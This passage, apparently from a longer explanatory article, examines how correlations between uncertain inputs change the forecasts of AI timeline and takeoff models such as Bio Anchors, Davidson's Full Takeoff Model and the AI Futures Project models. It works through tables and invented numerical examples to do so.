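Perfect correlation gives a 14% chance of a wait over ten years, but other kinds of dependence can give a higher one. Suppose that in 24% of runs all three rates are in the slowest 24% of their ranges, but within those runs the slowest algorithmic progress is paired with the least slow spending growth, and vice versa. Total growth is then below 0.6 in all of those runs, so the chance of a wait over ten years is at least 24%. Perfect correlation instead combines the slowest values of all three rates, which makes a few runs extremely slow and leaves others with growth just above 0.6.

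These bounds are often too wide to settle a decision because they allow patterns of dependence that nobody believes in. For example, algorithms and spending would need a correlation of −0.96 for the three rates to offset each other exactly. The bounds can also be wider than the inputs require if the same quantity appears twice in a formula and the calculation treats the two appearances as unrelated. Ruling out some patterns, such as by specifying that two inputs are positively dependent, can make the bounds more useful.

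### Reporting three runs together

An easier practice is to run the model at zero, default and full correlation and publish all three results. For full correlation, the computer draws one percentile per run and gives every input its value at that percentile. It reverses the percentile for inputs that move the forecast in the opposite direction, such as the gap. The joint handbook likewise advises analysts to build models that let them easily switch correlation off.

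For the running example with a gap of exactly 6 OOMs, the results are:

| Dependence between growth rates | 10th to 90th percentile of the wait (years) | Chance of a wait under 4 years | Chance of a wait over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero correlation | 5.0 to 8.6 | 0.3% | 3.9% |
| Default of 0.25 | 4.8 to 9.2 | 1.0% | 6.8% |
| Full correlation | 4.4 to 11.1 | 4.3% | 14% |
| Any dependence (outer limits) | 3.9 to 15.9 | at most 12% | at most 37% |

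The first three rows take little effort to produce. They show that errors in the default correlation matter little for a plan that depends on AI arriving in five to nine years, but matter more for one that depends on ruling out arrival within four years. When inputs push the forecast in the same direction, full correlation gives the largest possible standard deviation of their sum, but the fourth row shows that it does not give the largest possible tail probabilities. A forecaster claiming that an outcome is nearly impossible should therefore also calculate the outer limit on its probability, or explain why the dependence patterns that approach that limit are implausible.

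## Dependence in compute-based timeline and takeoff models

Two of the best-known forecasts based on effective compute come from reports for Open Philanthropy. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, usually called Bio Anchors, estimates when someone will be able to afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) extends that framework to estimate how fast AI will go from useful to fully capable. Their dates are now mainly of historical interest, but the reports show several ways dependence can enter a model, some of them easy to miss.

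### Bio Anchors and its uncertain requirement

The main uncertain quantity in Cotra's Bio Anchors is the computation needed to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms. Bio Anchors represents it as a weighted mixture of hypotheses. Each hypothesis has an estimate based on a biological quantity, such as the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime or all the computation in evolution. A simulation picks a hypothesis according to its weight, then draws a requirement from that hypothesis's range.

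Several hypotheses differ in their horizon length, which is how long the AI has to "think" about each piece of training data. (This is not the time horizon that METR measures.) Choosing a horizon of a month instead of ten seconds raises the computation required by about five orders of magnitude.

Davidson summarises the growth assumptions of Bio Anchors with single figures. Computation per dollar and algorithmic efficiency each double every 2.5 years, and spending on the largest training run grows at only 3% a year after reaching about $200 billion. If a modeller fixes all these paths, the forecast date depends only on the compute requirement, so there are no pairs of uncertain inputs to correlate. The forecast is then too narrow because it omits uncertainty about growth.

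A mixture can also create dependence without the modeller specifying a correlation coefficient. If each hypothesis has its own rate of algorithmic progress, drawing a hypothesis also determines the rate. The hypothesis is then a latent variable, like the investment factor in the earlier section.

### What the Full Takeoff Model draws

Davidson measures takeoff from the point when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to the point when it could automate all of them. AI that can perform essentially all these tasks as well as a human professional is artificial general intelligence (AGI). Two parameters matter most for the length of takeoff. The AGI training requirement is the computation needed to train AGI with 2020 algorithms. The effective FLOP (floating-point operations) gap is the ratio of the effective compute needed to train AGI to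 that needed to train AI that can perform 20% of the tasks. Davidson's best guess for the gap is 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs), but he considers anything from 1 to 8 OOMs plausible.

Much of the dependence comes from the model's equations. Research spending drives both hardware and software, and AI speeds up both once it automates research tasks. AI also raises economic output, which pays for larger training runs. In Davidson's simulations, automation makes takeoff about 2.5 times as fast. Investment also accelerates in every area at once when investors "wake up" to AI's potential. Davidson's best guess is that this happens when AI could readily automate 6% of tasks. The wake-up works like a common shock, except that the model calculates its date.

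Epoch AI coded the model and ran 10,000 simulations to cover the remaining uncertainty. For most parameters, Davidson chose a conservative value, a best guess and an aggressive value. According to the notes in Open Philanthropy's published version, half the draws fall on each side of the best guess, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale out to the conservative or aggressive value. The training requirement instead comes from the Bio Anchors distribution. Davidson raised it by a factor of 10 because AGI is a more demanding target than transformative AI, and cut the probability of needing more computation than evolution used from 10% to 4%.

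The simulation correlates some of these inputs. In the public code, Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, users set rank correlations between groups of parameters in a spreadsheet. Davidson's summary describes the three most important correlations as medium or strong, and their numerical values are in an accompanying spreadsheet.

| Pair | Correlation | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of investment in different areas of AI | Strong, positive | If spending grows quickly in one area, it probably will in others |
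| AGI training requirement and effective FLOP gap | Medium, positive | Costly training methods may be necessary for AGI but not for automating 20% of tasks |
| AGI training requirement and growth of investment | Medium, negative | With a lower requirement, investment starts from a lower base and can grow faster |

Davidson thinks the correlations are too high, which would make extreme outcomes too common in the results. He adds that his sampling has the opposite effect, because no parameter can fall outside the range between its conservative and aggressive values. However, the instructions for Epoch AI's code describe those values as the 5th and 95th percentiles. If the simulation worked that way, a tenth of each parameter's draws fell outside the range, and the sampling did less to offset the high correlations.

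Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lists four published analyses: the main simulation, a version with lower training requirements, a test of each parameter's importance and a comparison of scenarios. Neither these analyses nor Davidson's summary compares the simulation with and without correlations, so the published results don't show how much the correlations matter.

### The same correlation can narrow one output and widen another

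The sign rule at least gives the direction of each effect. A higher training requirement delays AGI and tends to lengthen takeoff. Faster investment growth does the reverse. A wider effective FLOP gap lengthens takeoff, but if the requirement for AGI stays the same, it also makes AGI arrive sooner, because AI becomes useful at a lower level of effective compute and can start speeding up research earlier.

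| Correlation | Effect on the range of arrival dates | Effect on the range of takeoff times |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in different areas, positive | Widens | Widens |
| Requirement and gap, positive | Narrows | Widens |
| Requirement and investment growth, negative | Widens | Widens |

All three correlations should therefore make the estimate of takeoff speed less certain, while their effects on the arrival date partly cancel. A modeller who wanted to choose correlations cautiously would have to decide which output to be cautious about.

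Davidson compared the two models for three training requirements, and the larger requirements also had larger gaps. He calculated the dates in 2023.

| Operations needed to train AGI | Effective FLOP gap (OOMs) | Transformative AI in Bio Anchors | Full automation in the Full Takeoff Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³ | 3 | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10³⁶ | 4 | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10³⁹ | 6 | 2062 | 2050 |

Raising the requirement a millionfold delays the date by 19 years in Bio Anchors and by 12 in the Full Takeoff Model. Part of the difference arises because the last row pairs the higher requirement with a wider gap. If the gap had stayed at 4 OOMs, useful AI would have arrived later, pushing the date past 2050.

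### Why the requirement and the gap move together

The gap can't be larger than the distance between today's systems and AGI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who gave Davidson feedback, concluded that anyone who lowers the model's training requirement should probably lower the gap too.

The simulation enforces a stricter version of this limit. If a set of draws implies that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research, the simulation keeps the training requirement and redraws everything else. The model's code places the effective compute needed for 1% automation about 1.5 times as many OOMs below AGI as that needed for 20%. A requirement of 10³⁰ operations, about 5.5 OOMs above the largest run when Davidson wrote, therefore rules out gaps above roughly 3.7 OOMs, while a requirement of 10³⁶ rules out almost none of his range. This redrawing adds to the positive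 correlation he had already set between the requirement and the gap.

It also changes the central estimate. The median gap falls from 4 OOMs to 3.3, and this alone shortens the median takeoff from about five years to about four. Allowing for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy brings it down to three.

Redrawing the training requirement as well would have made low requirements rarer and the forecast dates later. Davidson did not redraw it because Bio Anchors had already lowered the probability of low requirements to reflect the limits of current AI, so he would have counted the same evidence twice.

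His other reason for the pairing is horizon length. Training on short tasks might be enough to automate 20% of cognitive work, while AGI might need training on tasks that last weeks or months. A need for long-horizon training would then raise both the requirement and the gap. A modeller could represent this directly by drawing the horizon first. As an invented example, suppose there is a 50% chance that AGI needs long-horizon training. If it does, the average requirement is 10³⁶ operations and the average gap is 5 OOMs. If it doesn't, the averages are 10³¹ operations and 2 OOMs. If the requirement and the gap vary independently around these averages, with standard deviations of 2 OOMs and 1 OOM respectively, their overall correlation is 0.65. People who disagree about the model could then debate whether AGI requires long-horizon training, which is a clearer question than how strong a "medium"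 correlation should be.

The code also links the effective compute thresholds for all levels of automation, because it calculates them from only the requirement and the gap. A list of correlations would not show this link. Suppose a forecaster learns that the hardest tasks are a thousand times harder to automate than she thought, but keeps her estimate for 20% automation at 10³² operations. She raises the requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ and the gap from 4 OOMs to 7. The threshold for 5% automation then falls from about 10³⁰·⁶ to 10²⁹·⁵, and investors wake up around 2.5 years earlier. This happens because the formula stretches the whole scale when the gap widens, even though nothing she learned about the hardest tasks justifies making the easiest ones easier.

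### Early arrival and fast takeoff

In the simulations, the difficulty of AGI is strongly related to the speed of takeoff. Davidson ran them once with a median requirement of about 10³⁶ operations and once with about 10³¹. These results are from 2023 and are not current forecasts.

| Output | Median requirement 10³⁶ | Median requirement 10³¹ |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation possible, 10th percentile | 2030 | 2027 |
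| Median | 2043 | 2034 |
| 80th percentile | 2070 | 2044 |
| Takeoff time, 10th percentile (years) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Median | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 90th percentile | 12.5 | 6.1 |

If AGI is easier to develop, it arrives sooner. Takeoff is also faster, because the gap tends to be smaller and developers can cross it more quickly. They can rapidly increase the largest training run by giving it a bigger share of the world's AI chips, but only until that share reaches a cap. Davidson estimated that the share had room to grow by 3 to 4 orders of magnitude when he wrote, but would have room for only 1 to 2 by 2030. More of this rapid growth is therefore still possible if takeoff happens early.

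This makes small gaps especially quick to cross. If a larger share of chips provides 1 OOM, then in a simple version of the model without AI automation, a 4-OOM gap takes about eight years to cross, but a 2-OOM gap takes only two to three.

A smaller example shows how much of the relation can come from the correlation alone. In the running example, AGI is 6 OOMs away and effective compute grows by 0.95 OOMs a year, with log standard deviations of 0.25 and 0.21. The smaller example adds an effective FLOP gap with a median of 2 OOMs and a log standard deviation of 0.5. These numbers are invented. Growth is constant within each run, so the gap doesn't affect the arrival date.

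| Correlations | Correlation between log arrival time and log takeoff time | If arrival is in its earliest tenth, chance that takeoff is in its fastest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs independent | 0.25 | 19% |
| 0.5 between distance to AGI and gap | 0.60 | 39% |
| Also −0.5 between distance and growth | 0.61 | 40% |

The first row is above 10% because fast growth shortens both the arrival time and the takeoff time. Adding the correlation between distance and gap doubles the chance that an early arrival comes with a very fast takeoff. It doesn't change the range of either time, so a reader who saw only the two separate ranges would not notice the effect. The last correlation hardly affects the link between the two times, but it widens the range of arrival times, as the earlier section on the sign rule showed.

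For someone preparing for AI risks, the combination of arrival date and takeoff speed matters more than the range for either one, because an early arrival leaves little time to prepare and a fast takeoff leaves little time to respond once AI is having large effects.

Davidson also concludes that a slower takeoff means earlier AGI if the training requirement is fixed. This is compatible with the previous conclusion, though it seems to conflict with it. Differences in the training requirement make early AGI go with fast takeoff. Differences in the gap at a given requirement have the opposite effect, which is weaker in the simulation.

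The second conclusion describes what happens in the model when only the gap changes. In reality, whatever widens the gap may also affect other inputs. For example, practical obstacles to automating the harder tasks could widen the gap and also make it harder for AI to replace people in research, which could both slow takeoff and delay AGI. To apply the conclusion outside the model, a forecaster would need to show that the causes of slow takeoff are roughly unrelated to other causes of delay.

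### A reviewer's objections

Davidson tested each parameter's importance by moving it from its conservative to its aggressive value while keeping the others fixed. Takeoff speed was most sensitive to the training requirement, then to the gap, followed by the penalty for having many researchers work in parallel and the returns to software research.

In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer pointed out that this test could mislead if a parameter's effect depends on the values of the others. The reviewer suggested averaging each parameter's effect over the possible values of the rest, and testing pairs of parameters together. Another suggestion was correlating each parameter with the outputs across all the simulated runs, letting the other parameters vary with it.

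In the small example above, making AGI 28% more distant (one standard deviation) while keeping everything else fixed has no effect on takeoff time. This calculation is appropriate for an intervention on one parameter. When deciding which parameter to research, the forecaster should instead account for the correlation of 0.5. If she learns that AGI is 28% more distant than she thought, the correlation means she should also raise her median for the gap, and with it her median takeoff time, by 28%.

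The reviewer also questioned the formula for effective compute, which multiplies hardware by software. This implies that a better algorithm multiplies effective compute by the same factor at every scale. The reviewer cited scaling laws published in 2021 for transformers and an older design, the LSTM, which show the transformer's advantage growing as computation to the power of 0.18. Going from 10²⁴ to 10³⁶ operations would multiply that advantage by about 150. Three improvements of this kind would multiply the effect of algorithms by several million.

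This would tie algorithmic progress to growth in computation, as the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues also suggested. Fast growth in spending would then have two effects: more computation, and algorithms that gain more from it. The product formula omits this link, so its range of growth rates would be too narrow. However, extending any of these trends over 12 orders of magnitude is speculative.

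### Letting the model choose investment

Davidson acknowledges that his model does not represent why people invest in AI, and calls his assumptions about spending before and after the wake-up "hacky". Epoch AI's later GATE model (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, 2025) calculates investment by combining a compute-based account of AI progress with an economic model in which investment responds to the returns from automation.

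A lower training requirement should then lead to faster investment because the returns would come sooner, so the model would not need Davidson's negative correlation between the requirement and investment growth. Modellers would still need to consider other pairs of parameters. For example, the training requirement and the difficulty of automating different tasks would still depend on each other, for the same reasons that the requirement and the gap do.

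### How newer data change the dates

With the same distribution of training requirements, the median date for AGI was 2053 in Bio Anchors and 2043 in the Full Takeoff Model. Both dates are out of date. In the original interactive version of the Full Takeoff Model, effective compute grew about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI later estimated that compute for the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year and that algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient each year, which together imply that effective compute was growing about 12-fold a year.

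Rerunning the model in early 2025 with these trends moved its best-guess date for full automation from about 2040 to late 2034. Keeping the old trends but assuming that AI systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research gave 2032. Making both changes gave late 2028. Separate scenarios for the same update ranged from 2026 to 2035. The early scenario used optimistic values for every input and the late one used pessimistic values, so this range reflects full correlation between the inputs and is not an 80% or 90% interval.

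The rerun also calculated the requirement from the gap, by adding the remaining distance to full automation to the estimated effective compute of late-2024 systems, about 10²⁷ operations. With a gap of 6 OOMs between 1% and full automation, this gave a requirement of about 2 × 10³² operations, almost 4 OOMs below Davidson's best guess. For any given estimate of current AI, the requirement and the gap therefore rise and fall exactly together.

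Whether a wider gap between useful AI and AGI brings AGI sooner or later depends on where the forecaster starts. Davidson started from an estimate of what AGI requires, so a wider gap meant that useful AI was closer and AGI came sooner. If a forecaster starts from what AI can do today, a wider gap puts AGI further away. As AI automates more work, evidence about current systems should become more informative than comparisons with brains and evolution. Starting from current systems will then fit better, and a forecaster who still starts from AGI's requirements could get the direction of the gap's effect wrong.

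## Dependence in time-horizon and research-automation models

Some newer timeline models start from what AI can do today and extrapolate to the point where it automates AI research. The best-known ones accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group replaced them in December 2025 with a single model, the AI Futures Model, which it has since revised. The earlier models still show how much a forecast can depend on whether its inputs are linked.

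### Extending a time horizon

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when AI companies would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task their best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. Its simpler method extrapolates METR's time horizons. It starts from 15 minutes, the 80% horizon of the best public AI model at the time, and calculates how long the horizon will take to reach the level a superhuman coder needs. Lifland put that level at 10 years of human work, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. The horizon's doubling time had a median of 4.5 months.

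The method also samples the shape of the trend. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay constant, a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before (superexponential growth), and a 10% chance that each would take 10% more. The table shows the wait under the two more likely shapes, before any speed-up from AI doing research, with a work year taken as 2,000 hours.

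| Required horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Wait with constant doubling time (months) | Wait if each doubling takes 10% less time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9.4 | 42 | 28 |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |
| 1,200 years | 23.2 | 104 | 41 |

The required horizon matters a great deal when the doubling time is constant but hardly at all when growth is superexponential, because superexponential growth reaches even an infinite horizon in only 45 months.

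A forecaster's beliefs about the shape of horizon growth and the required horizon probably depend on each other. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, favours superexponential growth partly because he expects AI eventually to outperform people on tasks of any length, which would make its horizon infinite. Someone who expects steady exponential growth must mean something different by a long horizon, and so might accept a lower requirement. A constant doubling time with a one-month requirement gives 42 months, and superexponential growth with a ten-year requirement gives 37. Independent draws also pair superexponential growth with a one-month requirement, which gives 28 months, and a constant doubling time with a ten-year requirement, which gives 73.

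Kokotajlo ran into this problem when he switched the later model to exponential growth and kept his other inputs fixed. The change delayed full automation of coding from 2029 to 2034, but he doubted that he should have kept the required horizon fixed. The same doubt applies to the criticism in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that changing only the input for superexponential growth could move the later model's date from 2028 to 2049. Part of that 21-year difference may come from using a new growth shape with a required horizon chosen for the old one. The sensitivity is still a good reason to look for a measure that is easier to interpret than time horizon.

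A different dependence widens the forecast, because two judgements rest on the same evidence. Lifland and Jurkovic used the faster growth in METR's time horizons since 2024 to support both a short doubling time and superexponential growth. If the speed-up was temporary, both judgements are too aggressive.

Suppose the doubling time is equally likely to be 3.5 or 7 months, and growth is equally likely to be exponential or superexponential. With a ten-year requirement, the fastest combination takes 29 months, the slowest takes 114, and the other two take 57. If the two parameters are independent, each extreme has a 25% chance. If the shorter doubling time always comes with superexponential growth, each extreme has a 50% chance and the 57-month outcome never occurs.

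### Inputs with no uncertainty

The April model fixed the current horizon at 15 minutes and the superexponential change at 10% per doubling. Because a fixed input cannot be correlated with anything, the model could not represent the correlation between current horizon and growth rate that arises when both are estimated from the same trend.

Using a fixed value for the current horizon probably did little harm. If the true horizon were twice as long, the wait would be one doubling shorter, or 4.5 months, whereas Lifland's interval for the required horizon spans about 14 doublings. Fixing the reduction in doubling time at 10% per doubling was more serious. If the required horizon is ten years, a 5% reduction gives a wait of 51 months and a 15% reduction gives 28 months.

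Lifland gave this input a range in May 2025, which moved the median by only one month. The uncertainty could still matter, because faster and slower values can offset each other at the median and still widen the distribution.

The May update also made superexponential growth more likely to begin as horizons lengthen. Lifland explained that the probability of superexponential growth depends on the starting horizon, so a user who enters a much shorter starting horizon should also lower the chance that growth is already superexponential. In the April version, even a starting horizon of one nanosecond would have produced a superhuman coder within 45 months in every superexponential run with the median doubling time.

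### Adding up the gaps

Lifland preferred the other method, called benchmarks and gaps. It starts when AI reaches roughly the level of the best human experts on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR designed. It then adds the time needed to close a series of gaps between those tasks and real work at an AI company. The time-horizon gap comes from a separate simulation. Lifland's estimates for the other six, in months of progress at the 2024 rate, were:

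| Gap | Median (months) | 80% interval (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Handling large, complex codebases | 3 | 0.5–18 |
| Working without external feedback | 6 | 0.8–45 |
| Handling several interacting projects | 1.4 | 0.5–4 |
| Specialising in AI development | 1.7 | 0.5–6 |
| Becoming cheap and fast enough | 6.9 | 1–48 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 1–30 |

Lifland and Jurkovic drew the gaps from lognormal distributions with a positive correlation, because the capabilities are probably difficult or easy to achieve together. The size of the effect depends on the strength of the correlation, but the two extremes show what is at stake. These totals are calculated from Lifland's ranges, and the independent case is approximate:

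| Dependence between the six gaps | 10th percentile of the total (months) | Median (months) | 90th percentile (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 18 | 44 | 135 |
| Full correlation | 4 | 25 | 151 |

Correlation widens the range, as it did for the three growth rates in the running example, but here it also makes the median more than a year and a half earlier. This happens because each gap has a long upper tail, and one very long gap is enough to delay the superhuman coder. If the gaps are independent, there is a 47% chance that at least one falls in the longest tenth of its distribution. With full correlation, the chance is 10%. Correlation therefore makes this forecast more aggressive at the median and much more so at the early end. The difference would be smaller in calendar time, because the model assumes that AI speeds up research as it closes the gaps.

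When the inputs are independent, entering the median of each one may not give the median forecast. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* warns that the two can differ significantly. The medians of Lifland's six gaps add up to 25 months, well below the simulated median of 44. The two agree when the gaps are fully correlated, because every gap is then at its median in the same run.

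A positive correlation between the gaps is plausible, but some of the forecasters' reasons for their estimates imply a negative one. Jurkovic expected an AI that could manage very long tasks in huge codebases to have already closed about half of the feedback gap. If AI learns those skills slowly but thoroughly, an earlier gap may be long and the next one short. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch warned that if AI passed the earlier milestones without becoming good at planning, planning could become the main obstacle to working without feedback. Quick early progress would then lead to a longer delay later. A single positive correlation for all the gaps can't represent these patterns.

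Another link is between the codebase gap and the doubling time. Lifland estimated the gap by assuming a doubling time of three months and then adjusting the result, so a run with a longer doubling time should also have a longer gap. Calculating the gap from the doubling time in each run would produce that link without a correlation coefficient.

### From separate forecasts to one model

*AI 2027* used one model for the arrival of a superhuman coder and another for the takeoff that followed. Both depended on how much a superhuman coder would speed up AI research. A larger speed-up brings the coder sooner, because earlier systems provide part of it, and also shortens the time from the coder to superintelligence. Two simulations that sample the speed-up separately can give a reasonable range for each period, but they can't reliably estimate how often a fast takeoff follows an early coder.

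The scenario makes that joint claim. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says that the takeoff forecast influenced the spacing of the scenario's milestones, but that the timeline and takeoff forecasts mainly explained the authors' reasoning.

Each run of the AI Futures Model simulates the path from the present to superintelligence. The main early milestone is an automated coder, which could replace all the human coders at a leading AI company. The model tracks two skills, coding ability and research taste, which both improve as effective compute grows. Coding ability determines how fast a company can carry out experiments, while research taste is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Research effort is taste multiplied by the rate of experiments, and it raises software efficiency according to the growth equation from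 the earlier section on shared drivers. A larger β in that equation means that further improvements become harder to find more quickly.

### What determines b

Once AI has automated research, progress may accelerate or slow down. The model's developers summarise this with a ratio, b, which is the time each doubling of the research speed-up takes divided by the time the previous doubling took, assuming that only research taste improves, with no extra chips and no further gains from coding. If b is 0.7, each doubling takes 70% as long as the last, and if b is above 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

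Let m be the number of times research taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. Then

b = 2^(β/m − 1)

Progress accelerates if taste improves faster than ideas become harder to find (m > β). In Lifland's December 2025 estimates, m was 0.248 and β was 0.315, so each doubling took 1.2 times as long as the last (b = 1.2). The median inputs of *AI 2027* had implied a b of about 0.7. Lifland's uncertainty was large, with b below 1 in 38% of the new model's simulations and below 0.7 in 17%.

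Since b depends on the ratio of β to m, the sign rule applies. If the two inputs are positively correlated, their variations partly cancel and very low values of b become rarer. The next table uses Lifland's central values, but the log standard deviation of 0.6 for each input is invented.

| Correlation between log β and log m | Chance that b is below 1 | Chance that b is below 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
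| −0.5 | 41% | 18% |
| 0 | 39% | 13% |
| +0.5 | 35% | 5% |

The chance of any acceleration changes little, but the chance of acceleration as strong as in *AI 2027* changes more than threefold. There is a reason to expect β and m to be positively correlated. If researchers overestimate how much software efficiency has improved, each true doubling of efficiency must have required more research than they thought, which raises β. Each doubling must also have come with a larger improvement in taste, which raises m.

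Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* weighs similar opposing forces by comparing the growth of software efficiency with that of human research effort. It finds that software efficiency has probably grown faster, which favours acceleration. A 2025 model by Davidson and Houlden also relies mainly on software efficiency. It adjusts the efficiency trend upwards to include improvements in what AI can do with the same computation, and converts the gains into an equivalent number of parallel workers. An error in that trend or in the conversion could affect both the estimated speed of progress and the estimate of whether progress accelerates. A simulation should draw such an error once per run and use it in both calculations.

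### Early coders and fast takeoff

Very low values of b were more common when coding automation came early. Among runs that reached a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% had a b at or below the *AI 2027* median, compared with 17% of all runs. If those runs are roughly the earliest tenth and the dependence follows a Gaussian copula, the correlation between early arrival and low b is about 0.3.

The developers give two causes. First, they set correlations between the inputs that govern how fast coding ability and research taste improve. Second, some inputs make automation more powerful both before and after the superhuman coder. Judging from the equations, β should be one of these inputs. When β is low, extra research effort keeps producing gains, so AI assistance speeds up progress towards the superhuman coder and also lowers b afterwards.

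The two percentages can't show how much each cause contributes. In an invented example, early arrival and low b each have a loading of 0.4 on a shared input, and their remaining parts, which represent coding and taste, have an assigned correlation of 0.2. The overall correlation between early arrival and low b is then 0.4² + 0.84 × 0.2 = 0.33, and about 34% of early runs have b in the most aggressive 17% of its values. Setting the assigned correlation to zero reduces the 34% to 25%, so each cause accounts for about half of the increase from 17%. But loadings of 0.57 with no assigned correlation also give 34%, and in that case the shared input accounts for the whole increase.

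The developers could separate the causes by setting the correlations they specified to zero and rerunning the model with everything else unchanged. Any remaining difference between early runs and all runs would come from shared inputs. They should compare the figure for early runs with the new figure for all runs, not with 17%, because changing the correlations could also change the overall distribution of b.

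The correlation a modeller sets between coding and research taste depends on how general they think AI skills are. If the same training improves both, the correlation should be high. METR's simpler model goes further and treats research taste and software engineering as one skill. If taste instead requires judgement that AI can't easily learn from tests with clear right answers, an early automated coder would be weaker evidence of a fast takeoff.

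The dependence between how early a superhuman coder arrives and how fast takeoff is affects how plausible the *AI 2027* scenario looks. The December model gave a 9% chance that a superhuman coder would arrive before the median date of the earlier time-horizon method, and a 38% chance that takeoff would be as fast as the earlier takeoff model's median. If the two were independent, both would happen in 3.4% of runs. With a correlation of 0.3, the figure would be about 5%, and under any dependence it could not exceed 9%, the smaller of the two probabilities.

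### Would a later start mean a slower takeoff?

The automated coder's arrival date also affects the length of takeoff, even when b stays the same. A user of the model found that removing superexponential growth in time horizons lengthened the period from automated coder to superintelligence from 2.7 years to over four. Time horizons were supposed to affect only the coder's arrival date, so one of the developers investigated. Nearly eliminating superexponential growth delayed the coder to January 2040 and gave a takeoff of four years and two months. Lengthening the current doubling time until the coder arrived in December 2039 gave a takeoff of the same length.

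The developer's main explanation was that computation grows more slowly by 2040, so new chips contribute less to a late takeoff. He added that a higher requirement for the coder also makes automation more gradual, and that he had not fully separated the two effects.

Kokotajlo doubts that short timelines correlate with fast takeoff. He thinks takeoff might be extremely fast if it starts late, because vast amounts of computation will have accumulated by then. The first methods to reach the threshold might also use computation inefficiently, leaving plenty of room for improvement. His argument depends on how much computation already exists, whereas the model's result depends partly on how fast it is still growing.

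An example with invented numbers shows why the cause of the delay matters. Suppose an automated coder needs 6 OOMs more effective compute than today's systems have, and computation grows by 0.5 OOMs a year. If algorithms improve by 0.7 OOMs a year, the coder arrives in 5 years, with 2.5 OOMs coming from computation. If algorithms improve by only 0.25 OOMs a year, it arrives in 8 years, with 4 OOMs coming from computation. The later coder therefore has about 30 times as much computation available for running experiments and copies of itself.

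Whether this produces a faster takeoff depends on why algorithmic progress was slow. If research has poor returns, they will continue to slow progress after AI takes over the research. If one idea was missing, such as a way for AI to keep learning after training, finding it could put the accumulated computation to use all at once. If a collapse in investment caused the delay, much less computation would have accumulated.

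The dispute is therefore partly about which causes of delay are most likely. Grouping the simulated runs by cause would show whether late arrival goes with slow takeoff in every group or only when poor research returns cause the delay. The model would also need a way to represent a missing idea, because its smooth equations represent every delay as slower growth or a more distant requirement. The most useful evidence from outside the model would be how much AI research benefits from a large increase in computation when researcher quality stays the same. Kokotajlo expected little evidence about takeoff within a year of the model's release, and thought the choice of model mattered more than the value of any one input.

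Forecasters can also lose the dependence when they adjust a model's output by judgement. After seeing the December results, Lifland moved his median for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032 and separately raised his probability of a takeoff within three years from 43% to 60%. These separate adjustments don't determine how often an early automated coder is paired with a fast takeoff. In the 2026 update, another of the project's forecasters reweighted the simulated runs to match his own distribution of arrival dates. This preserves the relationship between arrival date and takeoff, because each run keeps its takeoff. He also limited the length of takeoff with separate random draws, which changes that relationship somewhat.

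### Three anchors in the 2026 model

The update for the second quarter of 2026 reduced the model's reliance on time horizons. The model can now estimate the effective compute needed for an automated coder by extrapolating time horizons, the leading AI company's revenue, or coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up software engineers. Each forecaster runs the model separately with each measure and combines the results in a weighted mixture, with the most weight on uplift.

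Each anchor has its own inputs, but all three use the same projections of computation and human labour and the same account of how research improves software. So if computation grows more slowly than the developers expect, all three forecast dates will be too early.

Kokotajlo noted that his three estimates agreed closely although he had chosen the inputs without calculating the results, and this made him slightly more confident. The more independent the estimates are, the more confidence their agreement justifies. Averaging three equally uncertain, independent estimates reduces the standard deviation by 42%, but if their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the reduction is only 14%. The errors in Kokotajlo's estimates are probably substantially correlated, because the estimates share projections and one person chose all the inputs. The mixture itself doesn't overstate confidence in this way,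 because mixing three identical distributions leaves the spread unchanged.

The uplift anchor also has a simple version with three inputs, which shows how dependence can arise within a single anchor. Kokotajlo's medians were a current uplift of 2 (engineers work twice as fast with AI), a doubling time of 5 months for the uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

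Suppose, for illustration, that the current uplift could instead be 1.5 or 3, and the doubling time 4 or 6.25 months. If high uplift goes with fast growth and low uplift with slow growth, the wait is 13 or 33 months. With the opposite pairing, it is 20 or 21 months. The first pairing is more plausible if one survey influences both inputs. Staff surveys at the AI company Anthropic suggested that uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. If the latest survey exaggerated the benefits of AI more than the earlier one, the estimates of both current uplift and its growth are too high.

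If research taste and coding skill are correlated, new evidence about one should also change estimates of the other. Preliminary tests in 2026 suggested that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had matched human experts in research taste on tasks with checkable answers. Lifland raised his estimate of how fast taste improves, partly because of this research. Another of the project's forecasters also treated the result as evidence that human-level coding was closer, although the project's forecasting model does not use taste to predict when coding automation will arrive. His inference follows if the two skills improve together. To apply it consistently, a modeller would update the joint distribution of both inputs, because raising the median for taste alone barely changes the coding forecast.

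## How worldviews correlate the steps of a risk estimate

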